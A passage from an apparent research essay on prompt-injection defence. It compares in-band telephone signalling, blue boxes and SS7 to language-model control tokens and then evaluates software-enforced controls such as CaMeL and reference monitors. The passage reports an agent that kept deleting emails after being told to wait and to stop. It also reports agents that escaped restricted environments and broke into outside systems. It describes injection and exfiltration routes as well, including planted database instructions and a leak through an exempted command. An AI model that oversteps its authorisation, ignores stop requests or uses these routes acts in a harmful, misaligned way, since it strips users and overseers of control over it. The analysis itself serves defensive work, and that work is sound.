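- **The model cannot recover origin perfectly.** If trusted and untrusted tokens are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is ½(1 − T). T measures how far their vectors differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Words such as "the" occur in both kinds of text with the same vector, so T is below 1.
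- **Untrusted text affects control actions.** The model draws on the whole sequence when it chooses what to do, and it would be useless if it ignored the email it was meant to read.
- **Training covers only some wordings.** There are endless ways to say the same thing, and good behaviour on a finite sample does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism that works only inside such a model can guarantee semantic-faithful control or, therefore, perfectly prevent prompt injection.

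The premise about training is the proof's strongest part. It agrees with Edelman and colleagues, who proved that ordinary conversations don't determine which rule a model learns for identifying speakers. But the premise shows only that training provides no guarantee, while the proof concludes that every trained model must fail on some wording.

The premise about origin is weaker. A single "the" looks the same in any message, but a model reads tokens in context, and Edelman and colleagues' two-layer model can identify every speaker from the real special tokens. Pant and colleagues treat those tokens as forgeable, which is true of many tokenizers but not of the safe encoders described earlier. They assume the overlap without proof for vectors that already reflect context. They measured a partial difference between instructions and user text inside Llama 3.1 8B, but they averaged over whole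 texts, so the result can't show whether the model's states for individual tokens overlap.

The property also differs from resistance to prompt injection. An assistant that obeyed every instruction in every email, however it was worded, would satisfy semantic-faithful control but be completely insecure. An assistant that never obeyed an email but refused to summarise some because of odd formatting would violate the property, even if no injection succeeded. The theorem therefore supports a narrower claim, that training alone can't guarantee consistent control decisions across all wordings.

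The argument only partly applies to protected role signals. With a rotation or a role vector, the same word has different input vectors in instructions and data. If the two sets of vectors don't overlap, T is 1 and the error rate in the formula is zero, which is consistent with the perfect scores of Zverev and colleagues' classifier at the input. Pant and colleagues reject segment markers because an attacker can type them. That objection doesn't apply to a role vector, because software adds it according to a label.

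They exempt designs with a tag that text cannot write and that survives unchanged through every layer, and they name ASIDE as an early example. ASIDE only partly fits, because it protects the tag at the input but then relies on training alone to preserve it as the model mixes information from different tokens. The other two premises still apply in full, because the email still affects what the model does and the training examples are finite. The 41.3% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B shows that the exemption is too generous if it implies that ASIDE solves the problem.

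A model could enforce separation more strictly by preventing outside text from influencing the part that chooses tool calls. Su and colleagues suggest one-way connections between streams as future work, and Pant and colleagues exempt models with such hard barriers. But the barrier would also block legitimate uses of the text. If the user asked the assistant to put Friday's lunch in the calendar, the part that writes the calendar entry would need the word "noon" from the email. The other exempt option is to let the email influence the proposed call and have software outside the model decide whether to allow it.

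## Control tones in the telephone network and how far the comparison holds

For decades, the American long-distance telephone network sent its control signals over the same circuits as its customers' voices. Callers learned to imitate the signals, and engineers eventually moved them to a separate channel. Schneier uses this history to explain what is wrong with language models and why the same remedy is not available for them. The comparison fits tokenizers closely but models less well, because a telephone exchange never needed to process the content of conversations.

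### A tone for an idle line

A trunk is a circuit between two telephone exchanges that carries one call at a time. On short trunks, exchanges signalled with direct current, but many long-distance lines could not carry it. *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (Weaver and Newell, 1954) describes how AT&T's Bell System used a tone in the voice band instead. The tone worked on any line good enough for speech and took up no extra bandwidth.

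The equipment at each end played a steady tone while the trunk was idle, stopped it when a call began and restarted it when the call ended. On newer lines the tone was 2600 Hz, a high whistle. The tone that ended a call had to arrive through the voice path, so a detector had to monitor everything the callers said.

Other tones carried the telephone number. The exchange sent each digit as two tones at once, chosen from a set of six (Ritchie and Menard, 1978, *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*). Six tones make 15 pairs, enough for the ten digits and several control signals.

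By 1954, some AT&T lines already signalled at 3,700 Hz, just above the voice band, where a caller's voice could not interfere. AT&T preferred the in-band system for nationwide dialling because it worked on every type of line.

### How speech set off signals by accident

The detector received only sound, so it could not distinguish the network's tone from the same tone made by a caller. Ordinary speech also contains some energy at 2600 Hz. The main protection was a guard circuit, which compared the energy near the signalling frequency with the energy in the rest of the voice band. In simplified form, the detector responded during a conversation if

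S − G > τ

for at least 50 milliseconds. S is the voltage produced by sound close to 2600 Hz, G is the voltage produced by the rest of the sound, and τ is a threshold. A pure tone makes S large and leaves G near zero. Speech usually spreads its energy more widely, so G cancels S.

Some speech still triggered the detectors. Weaver and Newell tested detectors at five frequencies, most of them on about 20,000 calls, and found far fewer false signals at higher frequencies. At 2600 Hz, more than 90% of the false signals from speech came from the long "e" in words such as "feet". That sound has a strong high-frequency component and little energy at the frequencies where the guard circuit was effective. In one series of observations, they counted 69 false signals: 48 from speech, ten from circuit disturbances, two from adults whistling, one from a stray tone and eight from causes they could not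 identify.

A stronger guard circuit would have rejected more speech. But the detector would also have missed more of the network's own tones, because line noise affected the guard circuit as speech did. Providers of safety classifiers face much the same tradeoff when they set a threshold.

A false signal that lasted long enough ended the call, a fault engineers called "talk-off". The patent *Elimination of talk-off in in-band signaling systems* (Leonard, 1967) mentions complaints that birds, bells and chimes near a telephone had disconnected people. Its remedy was a filter that reduced any 2600 Hz sound from the caller to about a tenth of its power before it reached the trunk. The equipment added the network's own tone after the filter, at full strength. An amplifier at the far end restored the weakened part of the caller's voice, leaving almost no distortion.

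Safe tokenizers likewise handle outside text separately from the template's markers, but they make it impossible to forge a marker, whereas Leonard's filter only weakened the tone. That may have been enough to guard against a bird, but a caller trying to imitate the network could have played the tone louder.

### How callers imitated the network

Weaver and Newell had published the signalling frequency. A blue box was a device that played the network's tones into a telephone. AT&T found its first one in 1961, according to *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article by Gum and Oxford in the company's own magazine.

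*The great blue box phone frauds* (Flory, 1990) describes how a blue box worked. The caller dialled a free or cheap long-distance number, such as directory assistance, and the network connected the call to a trunk. The box then played 2600 Hz, and the equipment at the far end responded as if the call were over and waited for another. The caller's local exchange had received no such signal, so it kept the line open. The caller could then use the box's other tones to dial anywhere. *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system* (Kleinfield, 1978), a newspaper story, explains that the billing equipment recorded only the original call.

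The call was free because of both the tone and a mismatch between two exchanges' records. The far exchange had started a new call while the local exchange was still billing for the old one.

### Detection and prosecution

Schneier argues that AT&T could not fix the general problem by changing the tones, making them more complicated or trying to keep them secret. To catch people misusing the tones, the company's Bell Laboratories began developing automatic detection equipment in the early 1960s, and by 1978 computers were scanning much of the network for the devices. Police arrested 160 users in 1976, and courts convicted 144 of them.

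Detection still missed people who used pay phones and kept their calls short. Even when the company identified a line, it could be hard to prove who had used the blue box. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints testimony from a 1970s government hearing about cases in Las Vegas. The local company had noticed calls of 20 minutes or more to numbers such as an airline's information desk, which people rarely call for that long. FBI agents then waited nearby with a search warrant until the company told them the box was in use. An agent who had worked in Chicago thought this would be almost impossible in a large city.

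Catching callers could also involve listening to their calls. In *Hanna v. U.S.* (1969), the Supreme Court declined to review a conviction in which all the evidence came from the telephone company's tap on the caller's line or from information gained through that tap. Gum and Oxford write that privacy was a prime consideration from the start and that the early test equipment was fully automatic.

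The losses were small for a company of AT&T's size. It could prove about $1 million a year in losses from electronic devices, although the true figure may have been many times higher. All kinds of toll fraud, including calls charged to invalid credit cards or to other people's numbers, cost about $27 million in 1977, or about 0.15% of the $18 billion in toll revenue that Kleinfield reports. AT&T feared that without enforcement the losses would grow to hundreds of millions of dollars.

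### Why the network moved to a separate channel

In May 1976, AT&T connected exchanges in Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago with a system called common channel interoffice signalling. A data link between the exchanges' computers carried the control signals for many trunks, and the trunks carried only voices. Flory calls this the permanent solution to the blue box problem.

Fraud was only one of AT&T's reasons for the change. Ritchie and Menard list four faults of the old system, one of which covers both fraud and accidental interference. The table lists these faults alongside what they expected from the new system.

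| Fault | In-band tones | Separate channel |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 to 20 seconds to connect a call over several trunks | About two seconds once local exchanges joined |
| Range of signals | Few signals, and almost none during a call | Many more, including the caller's number |
| Interference and fraud | Customers' sounds could act as signals | Customers could not reach the signals |
| Cost | Signalling equipment at both ends of every voice channel | One link shared by many trunks |

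Separate signalling was also much older than the blue box. In a history in the same journal issue, Dahlbom and Ryan describe a 1922 commercial trial that used telegraph circuits to carry the signals for 240 trunks. The equipment stayed in service between New York and Philadelphia through the 1940s, but it spread to few other cities because it was expensive to maintain and few routes had enough trunks to justify it. According to Flory, AT&T's engineers rejected separate signalling again in the 1950s as too costly and difficult.

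By then AT&T had invested heavily in exchanges with moving parts, and the tones suited those exchanges well. Ritchie and Menard write that the opportunity for change came in the early 1960s, when engineers realised that electronic exchanges would eventually replace the older ones and would need faster signalling. The change therefore came with new equipment that AT&T wanted anyway.

Schneier credits Signalling System 7 (SS7), which became a standard in the 1980s, with separating control signals from voice. The 1978 articles show that the separation had begun several years earlier under a different system. The change was gradual, and AT&T expected that earlier system to cover about 80% of its trunks between long-distance exchanges by 1985. In 1978, undersea cables and satellite circuits still used an international system that sent control tones in the voice band. A blue box could therefore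 stop working on one route and still work on others.

Moving signalling to a separate channel also removed a useful check. When the digits travelled over the voice path, their arrival proved that the path worked. Once they were separated, a signal could arrive even when the trunk it referred to was dead, so the new system had to test the voice path as well.

### What happened to the separate channel

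SS7 stopped callers from controlling the network with sound, but it accepted messages from anyone who could reach the signalling channel. *Bad Connection*, an investigation by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, explains that SS7's designers assumed that only trusted telephone companies would use it. SS7 does not encrypt messages, check who sent them, or check whether someone altered them on the way.

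More than a thousand mobile operators now exchange such messages so that customers can use their phones abroad. Other companies can buy access through an operator or an intermediary. A surveillance company with access can pose as a foreign operator and ask a network where a particular phone is, which is a normal request when the phone's owner is travelling. Diameter, the protocol that 4G and most 5G networks use for roaming, supports encryption and authentication between operators, but Citizen Lab found that operators have largely failed to use them.

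Citizen Lab traced two surveillance campaigns. In November 2024, one tried to locate a well-known company executive by sending requests through several 3G and 4G networks. The other, observed in early 2025, used a text message with hidden commands for the phone's SIM card, meant to make the phone reveal its location. In that attack, a message channel again carried control signals, although the network had long since separated voice from signalling.

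More evidence appeared in November 2026. *SilentAir Hackers Intercept Calls, SMS From Inside Mobile Networks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the security company Enea found attackers had taken over equipment inside mobile networks and intercepted calls and texts, mainly those of Taiwanese subscribers. *Chinese APT exploits SS7, Diameter to spy on targets* (Cimpanu, 2026) attributes attacks through the SS7 and Diameter protocols, probably part of the same campaign, to a Chinese group.

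A week later EPIC, an American privacy organisation, published a report that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had commissioned in 2022 and refused to release. EPIC says the report shows that the government has known since at least 2022 that SS7 has major vulnerabilities and that attackers exploit them. According to Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, the report called the situation "perilous".

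Salt Typhoon, the best-known recent case, is weaker evidence about SS7 itself. In this 2024 intrusion, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into several American telephone companies, which they could have done whatever signalling protocol the companies used. *Wyden, Warner Demand Release of CISA Report*, from Senator Wyden's office, describes the intrusion as a result of federal inaction on telephone security. Citizen Lab's and Enea's findings are more direct evidence of what happens when an outsider can send control messages.

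### Where the comparison holds

A forged marker can reach a language model as a real special token or as ordinary text that imitates one. The table compares both with a blue box's tone.

| | Blue box | Forged special token | Imitation in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What responds to it | Tone detector | Tokenizer, then the model | Model |
| What sets it off | A tone near 2600 Hz | A name on the tokenizer's list, or sometimes a variant | Wording and structure that nobody can fully list |
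| Accidental version | A bird or a long "e" | A tutorial that prints a marker's name | A pasted chat log |
| Complete remedy | Separate signalling channel | Separate encoder for outside text | None known for a standard model |

The comparison holds best for special tokens. The trunk's detector responded to a caller's tone the same way it responded to the network's own, and a tokenizer gives a marker typed by a user the same ID as one inserted by the template. In both cases the fault lies in a component that follows a fixed rule, so engineers can remove it by keeping outsiders' content away from that component.

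Separating control signals from user input is much cheaper for tokenizers than it was for telephones. AT&T had to wait for new exchanges and then connect them, while a company running a language model can change how one server encodes text. Equipment costs therefore can't explain why common software still converts typed marker names into control tokens. Default settings and the habit of building prompts as strings are more likely reasons.

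Databases show that this kind of separation can work. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's computer emergency team, gives the example of a restaurant called Fred's Pizza. If a program pastes that name into an SQL command, the apostrophe ends the quoted text early and the database reads the rest of the name as part of the command. The program can escape the apostrophe, but CERT.at recommends a prepared statement, a form of parameterised query that keeps the name out of the command.

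This works because the database only has to compare the name with other names. It does not need to interpret the text as a request, just as an exchange with separate signalling does not need to examine a caller's voice. The protection also depends on programmers using it every time. If another program later reads the stored name and pastes it into a new command, the fault returns.

Sending control signals in the same channel as the message can create a security flaw when two programs recognise those signals differently, as happened with email. A line containing only a full stop ends an email, so the sending server escapes any such line in the message itself. In December 2023, Timo Longin of the security company SEC Consult published a flaw called SMTP smuggling, after the protocol that mail servers use. The standard defines exactly which characters make up a line break, but some servers also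 accepted others.

An attacker could write an end marker with one of these unofficial line breaks. The sending server did not recognise the marker and passed it on as content. The receiving server ended the message there and read what followed as the commands for a second email, which could carry a forged sender address. Because the second email came from a genuine mail server, it could pass checks of its origin. The main fix was to make receiving servers require the standard line break.

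As with the blue box, the attack depended on two machines determining differently where something ended. A similar mismatch can occur before text reaches a language model if a filter deletes only the exact names of markers but the tokenizer also accepts some altered spellings. An altered marker would then get through even if both programs followed their own rules correctly.

### Where the comparison breaks down

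Schneier's main argument is that "we can't separate an LLM's data from its commands", because data affects how a model works. He calls this a feature. The argument is about usefulness as much as security. The telephone network could carry a call without using anything the callers said, but an assistant could not summarise or answer an email without using its content.

Schneier goes too far when he says that language models modify themselves in response to input. Training changes a model's weights, but a deployed model normally keeps the same weights while it reads an email. The email changes what the model computes with those weights, and so may change what it does. That is enough for his argument, because an attacker only needs to influence the model's next action.

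Schneier's claim also combines two kinds of separation. One labels instructions and data separately, and the other keeps the data from influencing the system's decisions. Role vectors and rotated inputs provide only the first. A telephone exchange with separate signalling provides both, because nothing in it responds to the voice path. Pant and colleagues argue formally that training alone can't guarantee the second kind in a standard language model, though their proof has weaknesses. Schneier expects that a researcher will someday find a way to separate the paths for instructions and data.

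An anecdote in CERT.at's essay shows why a correct label may not be enough. A chief executive forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with the words "please handle this", wanting the secretary to check whether it was genuine. The secretary followed the email's instructions instead. Nobody had disguised the email as the executive's own words, but the secretary misunderstood how much authority the forwarded text had. A model could make the same mistake with an email correctly marked as tool output. CERT.at has seen no equivalent of a prepared statement for language models.

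Detection is also harder to transfer to language models. Weaver and Newell could measure how their detector responded at each frequency, then count its mistakes on thousands of calls. Text has no scale like frequency along which to test a detector, and the searches described earlier found ordinary spellings that worked almost as well as real markers. AT&T could also trace a blue box to a telephone line and send the police. The author of a malicious web page may be anonymous or in another country, and the model may read the page long after its author has gone.

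The later history of SS7 suggests that a separate control channel protects a system's operator only if outsiders can't get permission to write to it. If an agent loaded descriptions of its tools from another company's server and placed them among the operator's instructions, the labels would mark that text as having the operator's authority. Tokenizer defences wouldn't block it, because nobody would have forged a marker. The agent's operator would be trusting the other company in roughly the way that mobile operators trust one another.

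The telephone history also suggests that developers may separate control from content for reasons other than security. AT&T knew how to separate its signals in 1922 but adopted the method widely only when it promised faster calls and new services. Su and colleagues' parallel streams likewise promise both speed and security. In the telephone network, the same change made signalling faster and protected it from callers. In the parallel-stream model, however, every stream can still draw on the others, so a developer could adopt the design for its speed and leave much of the security problem in place.

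## Whether safety-critical control should travel with untrusted text

Telephone engineers shielded their control equipment from callers' voices. An operator can't shield a language model from outside text in the same way, but can move some decisions from the model to conventional software, which doesn't follow instructions in emails.

Five functions matter most for safety: stopping the system, granting permission, identifying the speaker, setting limits, and raising alarms. Each can be text that the model must read and obey, or a rule that software applies whatever the model does. The table shows both forms for an email assistant.

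| Function | Text the model must obey | Rule that software enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The user types "stop" in the conversation | A button ends the program and cancels its access to the mailbox |
| Granting permission | An instruction to ask before deleting anything | The mail server deletes only after the user clicks to approve |
| Identifying the speaker | Role markers around the email | The application's own record of the email's source limits what it can affect |
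| Setting limits | An instruction to send at most five emails a day | The mail server refuses the sixth |
| Raising alarms | An instruction to report suspicious emails | A separate program watches the tool calls and alerts the user |

### A stop request that depended on the model

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of an agent that was tidying her email. The agent was OpenClaw, which is open source, runs on its user's own computer and connects to services such as email and calendars. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in one inbox, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway, and carried on after she told it to stop twice, in different words. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking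 about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to shut down its processes by hand.

Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where asking it to check with her was enough. Her full inbox exceeded the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The agent then shortened the earlier conversation to make room, a step called compaction, and Yue said that her instruction was lost as a result. Nobody had attacked the agent. The reports rely on her account and differ about the damage. Tom's Hardware describes the agent as wiping the inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it tried to delete emails.

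The reason the stop messages failed is less clear. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists twenty English phrases, such as "stop", "abort" and "please stop", that end a run when the user sends one as a complete message. By default, any other message sent during a run goes to the model the next time the software calls it. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, so it would reach the model as more text to take into account. Readers told Yue that a plain "stop" was hard-coded. The list is undated, though, and may have been different in February.

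The listed phrases are sent through the same chat as other messages, but software acts on them before the model does. This makes them much safer than a request the model has to obey, provided the user remembers the exact wording in a panic. OpenClaw also has a setting that makes any new message abort the current run, whatever its wording. Even then, a program the agent started in the background may need to be stopped separately. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to do that, so that stop depends on the model again.

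### Signals can be forged or lost

The argument against in-band control has three premises: signals in a shared channel can be forged or lost, the model that reads them is a learned system whose behavior is not guaranteed, and safety-critical functions need guarantees. If all three are true, these functions should not depend on the model reading a signal correctly.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Outsiders have forged user messages that current models obeyed, and Yue's instruction disappeared even though no outsider was involved. Defenders can make forgery harder with safe encoders and protected role signals. OpenClaw can keep standing rules in a memory file that survives compaction.

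These measures help a rule reach the model intact, but the model can still fail to follow it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and three similar agents, all of which put trusted and untrusted text into one context. The agents keep much of their safety guidance in text files that the software adds to the prompt. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies this guidance, so text that arrives later can override it.

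Moving a signal to a separate channel doesn't prevent forgery unless the channel checks who is using it, as Signalling System 7 showed. Agents can have the same problem. OpenClaw's security guidance warns that when several people can message one agent, each of them can direct its tools with the same authority. OpenClaw uses session identifiers to route messages to separate conversations, but these identifiers don't prove that the sender has permission to do anything.

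An approval button also needs protection from the agent itself. If the agent can control the browser that displays the button, an instruction in an email could get the agent to approve its own request. The approval has to come from somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the user's phone. Passwords and cryptographic keys can then establish who sent it. This is ordinary security work that developers can get wrong, but it doesn't require a model to work out from text who is speaking.

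### The reader is a learned system

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Schneier's website, concludes that nobody knows whether a model can be immune to prompt injection while processing trusted commands and untrusted input through the same channel. Researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities give two reasons for doubt in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). A model can behave differently when it repeats a task, and even a deterministic model can take a forbidden action when an attacker changes its input.

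One reply is that models now resist attacks so well that the lack of a guarantee hardly matters. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks, in which 0.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their test without any added defence, though they caution that stronger attacks might still work.

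A low rate per attack can also add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 39%. Real attempts aren't independent. Sending the same failed email a hundred times may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than this estimate. OpenClaw cites published success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt.

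A better objection is that some rules take judgement to apply. For example, an operator may want the assistant never to share sensitive information. Whether a salary in a letter is sensitive depends on who wrote the letter, who will receive the reply and what they already know. Conventional software can't work this out, but a model often can if it is given the rule.

The essay on Schneier's site compares a model with a worker at a drive-through restaurant, who would refuse if a customer's order included a request for the money in the till. The worker knows what is normal in the job, pauses when something seems wrong and can ask a manager. The essay argues that current models are much worse at this, and recommends training a restaurant's agent narrowly and having it pass anything unusual to a person.

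Models also need to know the limits that software enforces. An assistant that doesn't know about a limit of five emails might promise to invite twenty guests and then invite only five. These are good reasons to put rules in the prompt, but they don't show that rules should exist only there.

### Safety-critical functions need guarantees

In computer security, a reference monitor is software that checks each requested action and blocks any that a policy forbids. It can guarantee this only if it checks every route to an action and the program it restricts cannot alter it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as the untrusted program. The monitor would then block a forbidden action whether an attack, a mistake or the model's own aims caused it.

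Such a monitor in the mail server would have refused every deletion Yue had not approved, so she would have kept her emails even if the agent lost her instruction and ignored both stop messages.

This works because software can check whether Yue has approved a deletion. It can't check whether an email is important, which is what she really cared about. In general, let N(a, s) be the decision that a person's instruction implies for action a in situation s, and let P(a, s) be the decision of the written policy. The policy captures the instruction if

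P(a, s) = N(a, s) for every action and every situation that can arise.

No program can fully verify this, because ordinary language is ambiguous and N is often undefined. A developer could ask a language model to write the policy, but the model might misinterpret the instruction, and the monitor would then enforce the wrong policy exactly as written.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a gap in the approval rules of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had mistakenly exempted a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that this command performs.

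People are another weak point because they may approve requests they don't understand, and constant requests are tiresome. In its May 2026 guidance, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands without approval by default when it has a single trusted user, and describes this as a deliberate choice about user experience. These users get no protection from the approval system unless they turn it on.

Guarantees matter most for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files, paying money or revealing secrets, and for the mechanism that is supposed to interrupt them. They matter much less for choosing the tone of a draft that the user will read before sending.

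### An email assistant with a fixed plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that enforces control outside the model. Untrusted text can fill in values but can't choose actions or permissions. CaMeL splits the work between a planning model, which never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads it but has no tools.

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Put the lunch from my latest email in my calendar and tell Dana the time." The email proposes lunch on Friday at noon but also asks the assistant to forward the user's latest bank statement to the sender.

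| Step | What the system does | What the email can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program with the steps below | Nothing |
| 2 | An interpreter, which runs the program line by line, fetches the email and stores it under a name | The stored text |
| 3 | The quarantined model reads the email and returns the time of the lunch | The time it returns |
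| 4 | The interpreter checks the policy and creates the calendar entry | The time in the entry |
| 5 | The interpreter checks the policy again and sends the time to Dana | The time in the message |

The request for the bank statement may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't open or send anything. The program contains no step that fetches a bank statement, and nothing in the email can add one. The attacker could still make the quarantined model return the wrong time, or a sentence instead of a time. A developer can have the interpreter reject anything that isn't a valid date and time, but a false time in the right format would pass.

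In symbols,

plan = F(user's request, tool descriptions),
actions = plan(email).

F doesn't take the email as an input, so the email can't affect which actions are possible. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, a term from conventional software security. If the user had added "and cancel my dentist appointment if they clash", the plan would include a cancellation, and a false time in the email could trigger it. An outsider can therefore choose between branches that the plan already contains.

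A fixed plan doesn't prevent every leak either. If the user asks the assistant to send a contract to the person named in an email, whoever wrote the email chooses the recipient. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it, so a policy could stop the contract from going to anyone who doesn't already have permission to see it. But somebody has to write that policy, which involves all the difficulties described above.

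### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent passes parts of a task to specialised agents. In one, the user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, and a messaging agent was to send the summary. Each agent had its own CaMeL. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to also send the applicants' details to an outside address.

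The coordinator's planning model never received the planted text, but its program pasted the summary into the request for the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its planning model received the planted text and added a step that emailed the details to the outsider.

Mixing instructions with untrusted text is the same mistake as pasting a stored name into a database command, and the remedy is similar. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each request between agents two fields, one for instructions and one for values. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the instructions. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so a planning model can't undo the separation by mistake.

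They measured the effect on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, with 949 attacked cases per model. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
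| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every attack that got past the separate CaMeLs did so by crossing from one agent to another. The researchers wrote no policies about values for these tests, so the results measure how well CaMeL protects the choice of actions, not how well it prevents leaks within a permitted plan.

### The cost in usefulness

On 112 professional tasks without attacks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the rate fell by an average of 13.4 points. The separate fields lowered it by another 3.2 points across all five models and 0.85 points for the strongest two, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

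Part of the loss arises because CaMeL's planning model has to write a program for tool output it hasn't seen, whereas an ordinary agent reads the output before deciding what to do. The researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also much slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

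On this benchmark, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, and adding CaMeL made the system less useful. An operator who looked only at these results would leave CaMeL off. The case for using it depends on attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences on five models against an attacker that revised its text based on which attempts worked. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Defences that preserved more usefulness gave less protection. PIGuard, a filter trained to detect injected instructions, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the adapted ones succeed. DRIFT restricts the agent's actions but also uses a language model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against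 DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4%.

Progent, which enforces a policy on tool calls, may suit some operators better. It lowered usefulness by at most 7 points, and adapted attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% without a defence. An operator whose agent can make bank transfers would probably still want stronger protection.

Some of the lost usefulness is unavoidable, because users sometimes want outside text to choose the action. One of the benchmark's tasks asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on such requests succeeded 87.5% of the time on an undefended GPT-4o-mini, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more specific kinds of request. Defences that restrict actions kept the rate at or below 11%, but often by allowing the agent only to read, which also prevents it from carrying out the legitimate items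 on the list.

The user could approve each item on the list separately. This keeps the decision with the user but gives up much of the convenience of having an agent, and a user faced with a long list may be tempted to approve everything without looking.

### The limits of treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents and finds that all of them involved information flowing somewhere it should not have gone. Software can prevent such flows by labelling data with its source and checking the labels before the data leaves. A language model makes this difficult because any part of its input may affect any part of its output. The safe rule is to give the output every label that its inputs had:

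labels(output) = labels(input 1) ∪ labels(input 2) ∪ …

A summary of fifty emails then carries fifty labels, and one email from a stranger makes the whole summary untrusted. After a few such steps, nearly everything the agent handles carries nearly every label, so the monitor has to either block harmless work or make exceptions. CaMeL delays this by keeping values separate and sending each to the quarantined model only when the plan needs it.

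A check outside the model can also be weak if it relies on the prompt's wording. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that records the source of each part of a prompt but decides what to block largely by looking for set phrases. The gateway intercepted all 100 attacks and none of the 50 harmless requests in a test set the researchers made themselves. An attacker could evade the gateway by rewording the instruction, and a security manual that quoted one of the phrases could trigger a false alarm. Checking a proposed action is much easier, since "delete" is a specific request to the mail server however the email was worded.

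Capable agents may also find gaps in the software meant to contain them. In an incident at OpenAI, agents undergoing internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards disabled, ran in separate environments with restricted network access. They could still reach a shared service that supplied software packages. Without outside direction, they used it to communicate with one another and get onto the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

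*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to poor enforcement. The package service could make network requests on the agents' behalf, and nothing checked those requests. The diagnosis is fair, but it also shows how much a guarantee depends on engineers finding every indirect route, which gets harder as agents get better at looking for them. Some of the models' own safeguards were off, so the incident is also a reason to keep them on even when the agents' containment seems secure.

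### Telling the model and enforcing the rule outside it

The most defensible position is to state the rules in the prompt and enforce the most important ones in software. OpenClaw recommends something close to this, calling the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer" and reserving hard enforcement for "anything whose blast radius you would not accept on a bad day". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise accepts that models should interpret requests and make plans, as long as something independent of the model authorises protected actions.

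Permissions and stop commands can both be communicated to the model and enforced by software outside it. An assistant told that it needs approval to delete emails can collect its suggestions into one list instead of being refused fifty times, and the mail server still refuses if the assistant tries to delete without approval. When the user presses stop, the software can tell the model to leave the mailbox in order, then cut off its access ten seconds later whether or not it has finished. Strangers should not be able to trigger this stop, as they could with Anthropic's test string, which stopped Claude regardless of who had written it.

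Alarms need a part that works independently of the model more than the other functions do, because an attacker who controls the model can also instruct it not to raise the alarm. In the contest that OpenClaw cites, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so an in-band alarm would have failed in every successful attack. A program that watches tool calls and a role probe can both raise false alarms, but neither relies on the model to report its own actions.

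Operators have to decide which rules are worth enforcing. If p is the chance that the model gets an action wrong, H the harm when it does and c the cost of a check, the check is worthwhile when

p × H > c.

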